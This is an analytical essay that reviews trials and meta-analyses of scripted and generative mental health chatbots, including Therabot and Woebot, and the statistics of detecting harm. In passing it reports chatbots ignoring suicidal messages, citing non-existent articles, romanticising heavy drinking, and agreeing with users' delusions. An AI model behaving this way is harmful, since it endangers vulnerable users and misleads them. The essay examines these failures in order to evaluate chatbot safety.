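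Grading covers both severity and seriousness. Severity is the intensity of the event, while seriousness depends on consequences such as death, danger to life or hospital admission. A panic attack at home can be severe but not serious in this sense. The user's night in hospital makes the event serious, but a remote team rarely sees medical records and may never learn about the admission.

An investigator then decides whether the treatment caused the event, typically choosing between labels such as "unrelated", "possible" and "probable". An argument at work looks unrelated unless the investigator reads the chatbot conversation that preceded it. An investigator who works for the chatbot's maker also has a reason to choose "unrelated". Comparing randomly assigned groups is a better way to judge cause. If researchers count every event in both groups, regardless of suspected cause, unrelated events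 should be about equally common in each, so an excess in the chatbot group suggests that the chatbot caused the extra events.

The paper may still say only that there were no serious events related to the treatment, which would be accurate here if the investigator had blamed the office. Losses at each step multiply. If each of the five steps lets through 80% of events, the share that reaches the reader is

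$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

and if each step lets through half, it is about 3%.

The number of harms a trial finds depends heavily on how researchers ask about them. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a systematic review, lists the harms reported in each trial, and for several trials it notes only that there were no adverse events. But in a trial of an online treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, an obsession with flaws in one's appearance, researchers recorded mild events in 32% of the treatment group and 13% of a group that got supportive therapy. Most were bouts of anxiety near the start, and after three months they had passed for all but four people. Two of those four had trouble sleeping because of anxiety from the exposure exercises, in which people face what they fear. Such events are expected when a treatment works by making people anxious for a while.

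*Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety*, a review of trials in people with chronic physical illness, found 18 trials that reported on harms. Nine reported zero events, and rates in the others ranged from 2% to 11%. In the Limbic trial, researchers asked every week, and more than a third of each group reported a new health problem. Self-help programs are unlikely to differ that much in how many people they hurt, so most of the variation probably comes from how researchers asked about harms. A low rate is little evidence of safety unless a control group answered the same questions at the same times.

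### Trials that looked for harm

Some teams behind scripted chatbots did monitor for harm. Prochaska and colleagues (2021) ran an eight-week trial with 180 adults, some of whom received a version of Woebot for substance misuse. According to Sohn and colleagues, Prochaska's team reported no serious adverse events related to taking part. Most trials report less about harm than this, but the finding depends on the investigators' view of what was "related". The trial also measured depression with the PHQ-8, which doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts, so these could go unnoticed.

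Nicol and colleagues (2022) tested another version of Woebot on 17 adolescents with depression and anxiety, whose average age was under 15. They used safety protocols to detect suicide risk. These protocols protect participants and also produce data, because somebody has to follow up each alert and record the findings. With only 17 participants, though, even finding no serious events would be compatible with a rate of one in seven users.

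In a two-week comparison of generative and scripted Woebot, Campellone and colleagues went further, looking for adverse events both in the conversations and at the study's assessments. They found no serious ones and none they attributed to the device. Participants didn't know which version they had. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, compared with 34% in the scripted group, so if everyone made a guess, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version. Neither group therefore had more reason than the other to expect or report harm. The trial excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the past year, which was prudent but removed the people most likely to have a crisis.

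Such exclusions are common. Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people because of suicidal thoughts. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* also notes that chatbot studies mostly cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. The people these studies exclude may still use a chatbot released on an app store.

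Reporting is no better for mental health apps in general. Linardon and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials of mental health apps*, found that only 55 of 171 trials reported adverse events. In their pooled results, symptoms got worse for 6.7% of people in the app groups (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%), and the odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in the control groups (0.62 to 1.01). This is fairly reassuring about apps on average, but it doesn't rule out that apps make some people worse. If an app prevents deterioration in ten people and causes it in five, the app group will still have a lower rate than the control group.

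### How dropout hides harm

Deterioration rates also miss people who never fill in the final questionnaire. Suppose a trial has 200 people in each group, and 20 get worse with the chatbot but only 10 on the waitlist, so the chatbot doubles the risk. Of the 20, 16 leave the study because the chatbot upset them. Of the 10 on the waitlist, only 5 leave, because the others still hope to get the treatment. Among everyone else, 10% leave in both groups. The final questionnaires would then show that 4 of 166 people (2.4%) got worse with the chatbot and 5 of 176 (2.8%) on the waitlist, so the chatbot would look slightly safer than waiting.

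| | Chatbot | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Got worse | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Got worse and stayed | 4 | 5 |
| Did not get worse and stayed | 162 | 171 |
| Deterioration rate in the paper | 2.4% | 2.8% |

The harmful chatbot now looks slightly safer than waiting. Imputation would not correct this, because it would rely on data from the people who stayed, and they mostly did well. Researchers should contact those who leave and ask two or three short questions, including whether they felt worse and whether they needed medical help. A phone call works better than a form, though it costs more. Researchers should also ask why people left and publish the answers by group.

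### The rule of three

Even with perfect monitoring and no dropout, a small trial can't rule out rare harm. Let *p* be the chance that a user has a certain serious event during the trial. If users are independent of each other, the chance that none of *n* users has one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* at which a record with no events would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

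$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table's last column shows how many of a million users would be affected if the risk were at the upper limit.

| Users monitored without an event | Upper limit on the risk | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 81 (generative Woebot) | 3.7% | 37,000 |
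| 106 (Therabot) | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| 3,700 | 0.08% | 800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Sohn and colleagues' analysis of depression covered 7,401 people, of whom roughly half, or about 3,700, used a chatbot. Even if every trial had monitored all its users and seen no harm, the trials together could not rule out a risk of 1 in 2,000. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 monitored users, more than took part in all these trials combined.

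The limits apply only to the length of the trial and to people like those who took part. They are also valid only if the researchers detected every event. If monitoring catches just half of the events, the limit doubles, and the risk could be nearly 6% even when none of 106 users has a recorded event.

The same arithmetic works for replies if they are independent. Campellone and colleagues read all 2,207 replies the model wrote during the trial and found none that broke the guardrails, which suggests an upper limit of about 1 in 700 on the rate of violations. But replies in the same conversation are not independent. The team did find four replies it called undesired, and three of these came from a single session with a user who wrote in Spanish and got answers in Spanish. When faults cluster like this, 2,207 replies provide much less information than the same number of independent replies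 would.

Thirty thousand is also the easy number, because it applies only to an event that nobody has. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes happen without chatbots. To detect a doubling of the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, with an 80% chance of success, a trial would need

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0001 + 0.0002)}{(0.0001)^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

people in each group. Nobody is going to run that trial. Yet among five million users the extra 1 in 10,000 would be 500 people. Drug regulators have the same difficulty and handle it by collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Olisaeloka and colleagues say that the FDA's advisory committee on digital health recommended similar monitoring for generative mental health products, with definitions of adverse events written for AI.

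### The Therabot trial

Therabot is the best-known test of a generative chatbot on people with clinical-level symptoms, and its team recorded what went wrong in more detail than most. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began developing it at Dartmouth College in 2019. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the trial version used two openly available language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, and the team trained them further on therapy dialogues written by experts. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team trained its own model from scratch. That describes the trial version's dialogues more accurately than its models, which already existed.

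The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where they work. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists 142 people with depression, 116 with anxiety and 89 at risk of an eating disorder, so many had more than one problem. Dartmouth's press release describes the participants as diagnosed, while Psychiatric News says they reported the symptoms themselves. The team excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues.

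Researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app prompted its users daily to start a conversation. They could then use it without prompts for another four weeks, after which the waitlist group got access. Users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with the program, though one user sent 1,557 messages.

| Therabot's lead over the waitlist | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
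|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 3.50 points | 3.71 points |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | *d* = 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | *d* = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns (WCS) | *d* = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | *d* = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Like the PHQ-9, the GAD-Q-IV and the WCS are self-report questionnaires. In the first four weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waitlist. Dividing the difference between these changes by their standard deviation gives an effect size of about 0.58. These are large benefits for a chatbot, but the intervals around the estimates are wide. The interval for weight concerns at eight weeks ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

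Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives more prominence to another figure, a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot's users from their own levels eight weeks earlier. The waitlist group's scores fell by 4.22 points over the same period, compared with 7.93 in the Therabot group, so about half of the advertised improvement would probably have come without Therabot.

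Only seven people left the study in eight weeks, which is exceptionally low for a remote trial, so dropout is very unlikely to explain the benefit. But seven is still a large number when looking for rare harms. If all seven had been in the Therabot group and had left because it made them worse, that would be 6.6% of its users.

MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* is a letter from Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, an organisation of therapists. She objects that Therabot's developers ran the trial themselves, that treatment lasted only four weeks, and that the waitlisted control group did nothing, when talking about problems usually helps people, even if they talk to a pet or a journal. Therapists have their own interest in the matter, but she is right about the waitlist, and the team's own centre agrees that future research needs an active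 control. Her letter doesn't mention the trial's safety record.

### Twenty-eight interventions

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant's suicidal thoughts, and contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

Whether 13 corrections is a small number depends on whether they are counted against replies or users. About 100 people used Therabot and sent a total of some 26,000 messages. If it replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. But if each correction concerned a different person, about one user in eight got a reply bad enough for a professional to contact them.

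The 15 safety concerns can't be assumed to be harm caused by Therabot, because depressed people can have suicidal thoughts without using it. Comparison with the waitlist group doesn't help, because that group had no app and filled in questionnaires only every four weeks, according to the registry entry on Veeva. Staff could learn of suicidal thoughts in the Therabot group as soon as they read the conversations, while the same thoughts in the waitlist group might go unrecorded. The Therabot group would therefore likely have more recorded events even if the chatbot prevented some. Asking both groups the same questions every week, and recording separately what staff learned from the conversations, would give a fairer count.

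All this makes it hard to say what the trial tested. For the improvement in symptoms, it is mostly right to say that it tested Therabot, with staff present as a precaution. Even on the very generous assumption that the 28 interventions reached 28 different people and lowered each one's PHQ-9 score by an extra 5 points, the group's average would fall by 28 × 5 / 106, or 1.3 points, which leaves 2.2 of the 3.5 points to explain. Staff may also have helped indirectly, if users felt safer knowing that professionals were reading, and this calculation doesn't limit how large that effect could be. Still, it would be strange if most of the benefit came from people who almost never spoke to the participants.

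The staff who monitored the Therabot trial matter far more to its safety results. Dartmouth staff intervened 15 times because they judged that a participant needed a human. The app's automatic response, a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, might have been enough in all 15 cases, or it might have failed in two. The trial can't show which, because staff stepped in. Its safety results therefore apply to Therabot with staff, and nobody has shown that Therabot alone would be as safe. About a quarter of the participants were also in treatment elsewhere, so some had their own clinician to turn to.

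Heinz argues that no generative chatbot is ready to work alone in mental health, because users will bring it too many kinds of high-risk situation and nobody has yet measured the risks. He says that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." A study team must therefore be ready to step in, possibly at once, when a patient is in danger or the software departs from good practice. Jacobson adds that in tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of replies were consistent with good practice. That gave the team enough confidence to start a trial, but supervision still matters, since a 5% failure rate would mean 13 poor replies for a typical user with 260 messages. Staff made far fewer corrections than that during the trial, which suggests that the program had improved or that they corrected only the worst replies.

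There is a strong case for human supervision in a trial, but it is harder to provide for a product. At the rates in Dartmouth's Therabot trial, a million users would send about 250 million messages in eight weeks and need about 264,000 interventions. Olisaeloka and colleagues think that reviewing every interaction by hand is unlikely to scale, and suggest using classifiers to pick out the conversations a human should read. This may work, but Dartmouth tested a different safety system. A future trial could assign some users to have all their conversations read and others to have only flagged ones read, then check what the classifiers missed and how long help took to arrive.

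When reviewers read replies only after they are sent, a user may act on a bad one before the correction comes. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed professional to review mental health advice written by AI before it reaches a patient, according to Valley News. Therabot's supervision in the trial would not have met a literal reading of that requirement.

No larger trial with an active control has yet settled these questions. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several trials in clinical settings are finishing or about to begin, and that Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the program to users eventually. One registered follow-up, *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression in people with cannabis use disorder*, is planned to enrol about 15 people for four weeks without a control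 group. It can show whether such patients will use the program, but it will be very weak evidence on safety, because even if none of the 15 has an adverse event, the upper limit on the risk will be almost 20%. In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies. Two unrelated products share its name, so people who download a "Therabot" don't get the trial's program or its staff.

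### Harms on the list and harms off it

Before a trial of a scripted chatbot starts, a clinician can read the script and consider whom each line might hurt. An exercise about facing fears may raise anxiety for a week. A question about negative thoughts may sound like blame to someone whose situation is bad. The classifier may miss a message about suicide, or the program may offer a helpline that doesn't operate in the user's country. Some users may put off seeing a doctor because they feel they are already being treated. The list will have gaps, since users bring their own circumstances to every line, but it is short enough to manage, and most entries can become questions on a form. It protects users only while the chatbot keeps to its script, which Tessa later failed to do.

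Most of these harms can also occur with generative chatbots. In tests with simulated users, HopeBot, a program that screens for depression, gave generic reassurance in response to suicidal messages instead of directing people to emergency care. A further difficulty is that generative chatbots can cause harm with sentences nobody wrote in advance. In one study that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, a chatbot cited articles that didn't exist. In the Woebot trial, a user wrote only that they felt hungover, and the model's reply, which was meant to be empathic, was that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No one writing a mental health script would include that line, and few people listing expected harms would have thought of it.

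The hangover reply broke none of the trial's guardrails. Lists of prohibitions usually miss replies that nobody anticipated. A team can add a rule about alcohol, but it won't catch odd replies on other subjects. In trials of generative chatbots, researchers therefore need to ask users an open question, such as whether the chatbot wrote anything that upset them or that they regretted following, and to read some of the conversations.

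Trials of generative chatbots also need to count program faults and harm to users separately. Bad medical advice is a fault in the program, and it becomes an adverse event only if the user's health suffers. Olisaeloka and colleagues list Therabot's 13 corrections under adverse events, although a user who ignored the advice came to no harm. Medical device trials already record faults separately from injuries, as "device deficiencies". With both counts, researchers could estimate how often bad replies lead to harm and use the replies, which are much more common, as a warning.

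Some harm builds up over a whole conversation. A chatbot might reply sympathetically to 50 messages from a suspicious user and leave the user convinced of a conspiracy, though each reply is acceptable when read alone. A reviewer who marks replies one at a time will pass all 50. Harm may also begin when users lose access to the chatbot. Heinz told Valley News that some Therabot users had formed a bond with it and were, he thought, disappointed when the trial ended. His team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. A final questionnaire given before access ends can't measure that disappointment, so researchers should contact participants again a few weeks after they lose access.

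### Lawsuits, case reports and company figures

Trials are too small to detect rare crises reliably, so much of the public argument relies on cases from outside them. Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies, and psychiatrists have described patients who developed delusions while using a chatbot. Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, and three colleagues published one such case of psychosis in a patient who had not been psychotic before. Almost all of this evidence concerns general-purpose chatbots, which have no session plan and no staff reading the conversations.

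A detailed case can show that a harm is possible. A saved conversation may show the chatbot agreeing with a delusion, and a developer should act on that without waiting for statistics. But a case can't show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. Someone on the edge of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, and the chatbot use could be a cause of the illness, an early symptom or both. Lawyers and doctors also select which cases to pursue or publish, and a person whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue and rarely appears in a journal.

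Company-scale figures cover many users but don't measure the harm chatbots cause. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* cites an estimate that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Most of them may have been suicidal before the conversation, and the estimate doesn't measure whether talking to the chatbot made things better or worse.

The number that everyone wants is a difference. For *N* users,

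$$\text{harm caused} = N \times (\text{risk with the chatbot} - \text{risk without it})$$

Suppose a product has ten million users who resemble the general population of the United States, where roughly 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If the chatbot had no effect on that risk, about 1,400 users would die by suicide in a year. If it raised the risk by a tenth, about 1,540 would die, and if it lowered the risk by a tenth, about 1,260. In all three cases, hundreds of families would be grieving and some phones would contain terrible conversations with the chatbot, so a count of lawsuits can't show which case is true.

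SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review from August 2026 in which Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues sorted 119 papers on the mental health harms of language model chatbots into 22 types. They concluded that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users. The catalogue is still useful for planning a trial. Cases of delusion, for example, are a good reason to ask every participant, including those in the control group, about sleep, isolation and unusual beliefs.

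## Whether generative chatbots outperform scripted ones

Developers accept the less predictable harms of generative chatbots because they expect a program that converses freely to help people more than a script does. Most of the evidence on this comes from meta-analyses, which average the effects found in many trials. Reviewers can average the scripted and the generative trials separately and compare the two results. The usual method gives each trial *i*, with effect $g_i$, a weight $w_i$:

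$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum w_i\, g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the trial's sampling variance, which shrinks as more people take part, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects across trials. When $\tau^2$ is large, a small trial gets almost as much weight as a large one.

### Thirty-nine trials, eight of them generative

Sohn and colleagues pooled results for scripted and generative chatbots and found an effect of 0.31 on depression (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46) and 0.28 on anxiety (0.05 to 0.51). The individual results varied widely, and they estimated that chance explains only about 15% of the variation for depression and 6% for anxiety. Some of the remaining variation comes from who took part. The effect on depression was 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in subclinical samples (people with milder symptoms) and 0.07 in nonclinical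 samples.

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials as having a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew what treatment they had received and scored their own symptoms. Du and colleagues reviewed 15 similar studies but rated the risk of bias from measurement as low because the studies used validated questionnaires. Sohn's stricter judgement is better because people who know which group they are in can give biased answers even on a validated questionnaire.

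Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between scripted and generative chatbots on either outcome. The generative trials alone showed no significant benefit, which the reviewers attributed to the small number of such trials.

A deeper problem is that none of these trials randomly assigned people to one kind of chatbot or the other. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a control, so the trials of generative chatbots may differ from the trials of scripted ones in many other ways. The reviewers warn about this, and their list of trials contains a good example. The table sorts the 38 trials that measured depression by the people they recruited. The last column shows the average effect each set would have if the kind of chatbot made no difference and every trial had exactly the effect typical of its population.

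| Trials | Clinical | Subclinical | Nonclinical | Expected average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted (30) | 9 | 12 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Generative (8) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.21 |

The scripted chatbots would come out 0.14 ahead just because researchers tested them on people with more room to improve. That figure is rough, since it is a plain average that ignores the size of the trials. But a difference of about that size is large compared with a pooled effect of 0.31, and it could hide a real advantage of generative chatbots.

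### Significant for one kind, not significant for the other

Du and colleagues found that scripted chatbots had a statistically significant effect on depression of 0.266 (0.020 to 0.512), while chatbots based on language models had a non-significant effect of 0.407 (−0.734 to 1.550). The second estimate is too imprecise to show whether generative chatbots work better or worse than scripted ones, because its interval contains the entire interval for scripted chatbots.

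The estimate for the generative chatbots is the higher of the two. It isn't statistically significant because it rests on only three trials, which makes its 95% interval very wide. Statisticians calculate the interval by multiplying the standard error by a number that depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information they have. With many trials, this multiplier is about 2. Three trials give at most two degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier is 4.3, and with one degree of freedom it is 12.7. The published P value of .17 fits the published interval only if the analysis had between one and two degrees of freedom. So the width mostly reflects the small number of trials. It doesn't seem to come from disagreement among them, since the reviewers estimated the variance between trials as zero.

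Finding out which kind works better requires an estimate of the difference between them, with an interval around it. Du and colleagues found generative chatbots 0.095 ahead on depression, with an interval from 0.565 behind to 0.754 ahead. That result is compatible with either kind being much better than the other. On anxiety, generative chatbots were 0.525 ahead, with an interval from 0.26 behind to 1.311 ahead.

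### Three reviews with three answers

The strongest result in favour of generative chatbots comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose search for studies ran to May 2023. Generative chatbots reduced psychological distress by 1.24 standard deviations and retrieval-based ones by 0.52, a significant difference (P = .019).

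Only four of the 15 pooled trials tested generative systems, and one of them, a trial of Elomia on 82 Ukrainian students, strongly influenced the result. When Li and colleagues left it out, the overall effect on distress fell from 0.70 to 0.56. If the 13 trials that measured distress had roughly equal weights, Elomia's effect would be about 13 × 0.70 − 12 × 0.564, or 2.3 standard deviations. I find that hard to believe, because it is far larger than any effect in the Therabot trial, and Elomia used a much weaker model. The reviewers suggest that generative systems may be more effective, based partly on the two most influential trials, which they say both used such systems. But their own table lists the other, a trial of a chatbot for women with breast cancer, as retrieval-based.

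In this review, the effect also varied more by type of participant than by type of chatbot. It was 1.07 in people with symptoms or a diagnosis and 0.11 in everyone else.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of generative and hybrid chatbots and found an effect of 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59). Sohn found almost the same effect, 0.31, for mostly scripted chatbots, but the two sets of trials are hardly comparable. Several of the trials in Zhang's review had little to do with therapy. In one, patients asked ChatGPT about their upcoming anaesthesia. In another, physicians used it to help explain knee surgery, and two more measured the anxiety of people learning to speak English.

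With such a mixture, the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot. Zhang therefore also gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new trial of this kind would probably fall. It runs from −0.85 to 1.67, which includes both serious harm and very large benefit. The review reports a sample of 6,314, but its own table shows that the 14 trials enrolled only about 2,400 people. The larger figure presumably comes from counting people once for each outcome.

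Zhang also found that chatbots meant mainly for company and emotional support had an effect of 0.77, compared with 0.007 for those meant for a task such as giving information or leading an exercise. If this held up, it would favour generative chatbots, because they are best at easy conversation. But Zhang's definition counts a chatbot that explains an anaesthetic as task-oriented, and nobody would expect such a chatbot to relieve depression. The comparison is again between different trials with different patients.

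Zhang's review excluded any trial in which the control group also had a chatbot, because it was meant to measure the benefit of having one. That removed the trials that could show whether one kind of chatbot works better than another.

The newest review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026), covers ten trials of chatbots that teach CBT. Scripted and generative chatbots reduced depression by almost the same amount (0.25 and 0.27), but the generative figure comes from two trials, published in 2022 and 2023. Yuan and colleagues repeated their search in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria. Their list includes neither Therabot nor Limbic's app.

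The review's overall effect is 0.40, which cannot be an average of the subgroup effects, 0.25 and 0.27. The narrow intervals around the subgroup figures suggest that the reviewers calculated them with $\tau^2$ set to zero, so that large trials dominate. A trial of 487 people in Malawi, which found an effect of only 0.07, would then carry about half the weight among the scripted chatbots, compared with about 15% in the overall estimate. The subgroup figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 0.40.

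The comparison group again mattered more than whether the chatbot was generative or scripted. Yuan and colleagues found an effect of 0.53 against books and 0.19 against waitlists, a difference of 0.34. The effects of generative and scripted chatbots differed by 0.02. One of the two generative trials compared the chatbot with an ebook, and the other compared it with a waitlist.

| Review | Search ended | Outcome | Scripted | Generative |
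|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | May 2023 | Distress | 0.52 | 1.24 (4 trials at most) |
| Zhang | March 2025 | Mixed symptoms | – | 0.30 (14 trials) |
| Du and colleagues | July 2025 | Depression | 0.27 (8 trials) | 0.41 (3 trials) |
| Yuan and colleagues | August 2026 | Depression | 0.25 (8 trials) | 0.27 (2 trials) |

### The reviewers disagree about which chatbots are generative

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, tested XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot that teaches CBT. Li, Zhang and Yuan all count it as generative in their reviews, while Sohn and colleagues count it as retrieval-based. Sohn and colleagues count XiaoNan, another Chinese chatbot, as generative, while Li and Yuan count it as retrieval-based. When a subgroup has only two to eight trials, moving one of them can change the result. Such disputes probably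 arise over older systems because these often combined stored replies with some machine learning and their makers described them vaguely.

Emohaa is harder still to classify. Sabour, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A chatbot for mental health support*, tested it on 247 people in China. Olisaeloka and colleagues say it combines a rule-based program for CBT exercises with a partly generative one for open conversation about feelings. They also report that one of the trial's three groups got Emohaa, one got a rule-based chatbot and one was on a waitlist. Yuan and colleagues list 142 people in the chatbot group and 105 on the waitlist. Those add up to all 247, so it appears that people who had only a rule-based chatbot were included in the average for generative ones.

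Even the undisputed cases are mostly old. Li's generative trials used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and other techniques that predate ChatGPT. Emohaa's conversational model had 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the larger of Therabot's two models had 70 billion. Today's leading models are far more capable than either. Even with an up-to-date search, a review published in November 2026 can therefore provide almost no evidence about the chatbots people were using that month.

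### Trials that never appeared

All these averages depend on which trials got published. Suppose 40 teams each test a chatbot that does nothing, with 35 people in each of two groups. By chance, about one team will find a significant benefit, which in a trial of that size must be at least 0.47 standard deviations. If only that team publishes, the chatbot will appear to have a respectable effect. Chance errors are smaller in large trials, so selective publication tends to make published effects bigger in small trials than in large ones. Researchers use Egger's test to check for this pattern.

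Sohn and colleagues found evidence of publication bias for depression (P = .002) but not for anxiety. Yuan and colleagues also found evidence of it for depression (P = .03), although a second method detected no missing trials. Du and colleagues found none.

Differences in who was recruited, as well as missing trials, could also explain why small trials show larger effects. In Sohn's depression analysis, the three largest trials, with 1,489, 836 and 700 people, all recruited nonclinical samples, in which chatbots have little effect. The two smallest, with 20 and 17 people, recruited patients. Small trials would therefore show larger effects even if every team had published. This makes the test result less alarming, but the 0.31 is still in doubt because nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from each cause.

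The evidence on publication bias in the generative trials is confusing. Zhang fitted a model to estimate how a result's P value affects its chance of getting into the analysis, and concluded that significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to be included. Correcting for that should lower the average effect, but Zhang's correction raised it from 0.41 to 0.54. The ratio may be inverted, which would mean that non-significant results were overrepresented. The model also seems to have treated 44 effects from 14 trials as independent, so I wouldn't put much trust in either reading.

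Comparing trials of scripted and generative chatbots would cancel out publication bias only if it inflated both sets of results equally, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Disappointing trials of scripted chatbots have had a decade to surface, much longer than those of generative ones.

### Woebot with and without a language model

A direct comparison avoids most of these problems. The trial by Campellone and colleagues is the best documented. In October 2023, they randomly assigned 81 people to the hybrid version of Woebot and 79 to the scripted one. Both versions had the same introduction, friendly character and two exercises. Participants had never used Woebot and did not know which version they had.

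| After two weeks, unless stated | With language model | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Bond after three days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Problems reflected accurately | 98% | 69% |
| Active days | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health | 62% | 66% |

The researchers did not include depression or anxiety among the outcomes. The trial can't show which version relieved symptoms better, and it was too small to have done so anyway. With 80 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

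$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{80}} \approx 0.44$$

which is more than the average difference between a chatbot and a control group. Campellone and colleagues state that they did not plan the trial to detect differences and report only descriptive figures. The identical bond scores are also less precise than they look. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the 95% interval for the difference runs to about a third of a point either way.

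The one striking difference is in how accurately the two versions of Woebot restated users' problems. After each restatement, Woebot asked the user whether it was right. Users confirmed 286 of 292 restatements by the language model (98%) and 178 of 258 by the script (69%). The gap of 29 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and it bears directly on students' complaint that the first Woebot misunderstood them.

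The two versions did different tasks, though. The scripted Woebot had to put the problem into a category, such as a relationship problem, and could pick the wrong one, whereas the model could rephrase what the user had just written. Someone who reports a stressful day and a low mood is unlikely to object if told that the stress has left them feeling down. So the 98% shows that the model paraphrases very well, but not that it would be equally good at working out what kind of help somebody needs.

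People also didn't like the program more when it understood them better. By the end, bond and satisfaction were about the same in both groups. Two weeks may be too short to show a difference, or people may not much mind being misunderstood by a program that checks with them and lets them correct it. If the second explanation is right, developers who replace a script to fix its misunderstandings may gain less than they expect.

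The scripted group also used the program more. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may be more efficient because it understood people in fewer exchanges, but their figures only partly support this. Dividing exchanges by sessions gives about 25 per session for the generative version and 27 for the scripted one. Most of the gap in total exchanges arose because the scripted group started more sessions, though on slightly fewer days. Some of them may have been starting again after a conversation went wrong, or they may have enjoyed the program more. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives an interval of 0.1 to 3.9 for the difference of two sessions, so the true difference could be small.

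According to the results section, none of the model's replies broke the safety rules set in advance, but the paper's discussion of limitations calls the three Spanish replies a "guardrail break". Although those replies were harmless, the inconsistency shows that a perfect safety score depends on what reviewers count as a violation.

All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health when they ran the trial, the company paid for it, and the data are confidential. The company owned both versions, so it had no obvious reason to favour one on bond or satisfaction. But it did have a reason to want its guardrails to succeed, and members of the study team checked whether they had.

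The design isolates well the effect of letting a model interpret and word the replies while the session plan stays fixed. It provides very little evidence about open conversation, because the model filled slots in a structure that Woebot's designers had built. The model could not drop the exercise to ask about a bereavement, or spend an hour on one argument with a sister. People who expect generative chatbots to do better usually have this freedom in mind, and neither group's chatbot had it. Both versions were also cut down to a few features, so the scripted group didn't have the full Woebot either.

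### Other direct comparisons

*Investigating the Key Success Factors of Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, reports three randomised trials with 326 people in total. The researchers used both retrieval-based and GPT-based chatbots to deliver exercises intended to make people happier. They concluded that personal recommendations, conversations that adapt over several turns and immediate feedback made the exercises more effective. They favoured generative chatbots despite finding them harder to control.

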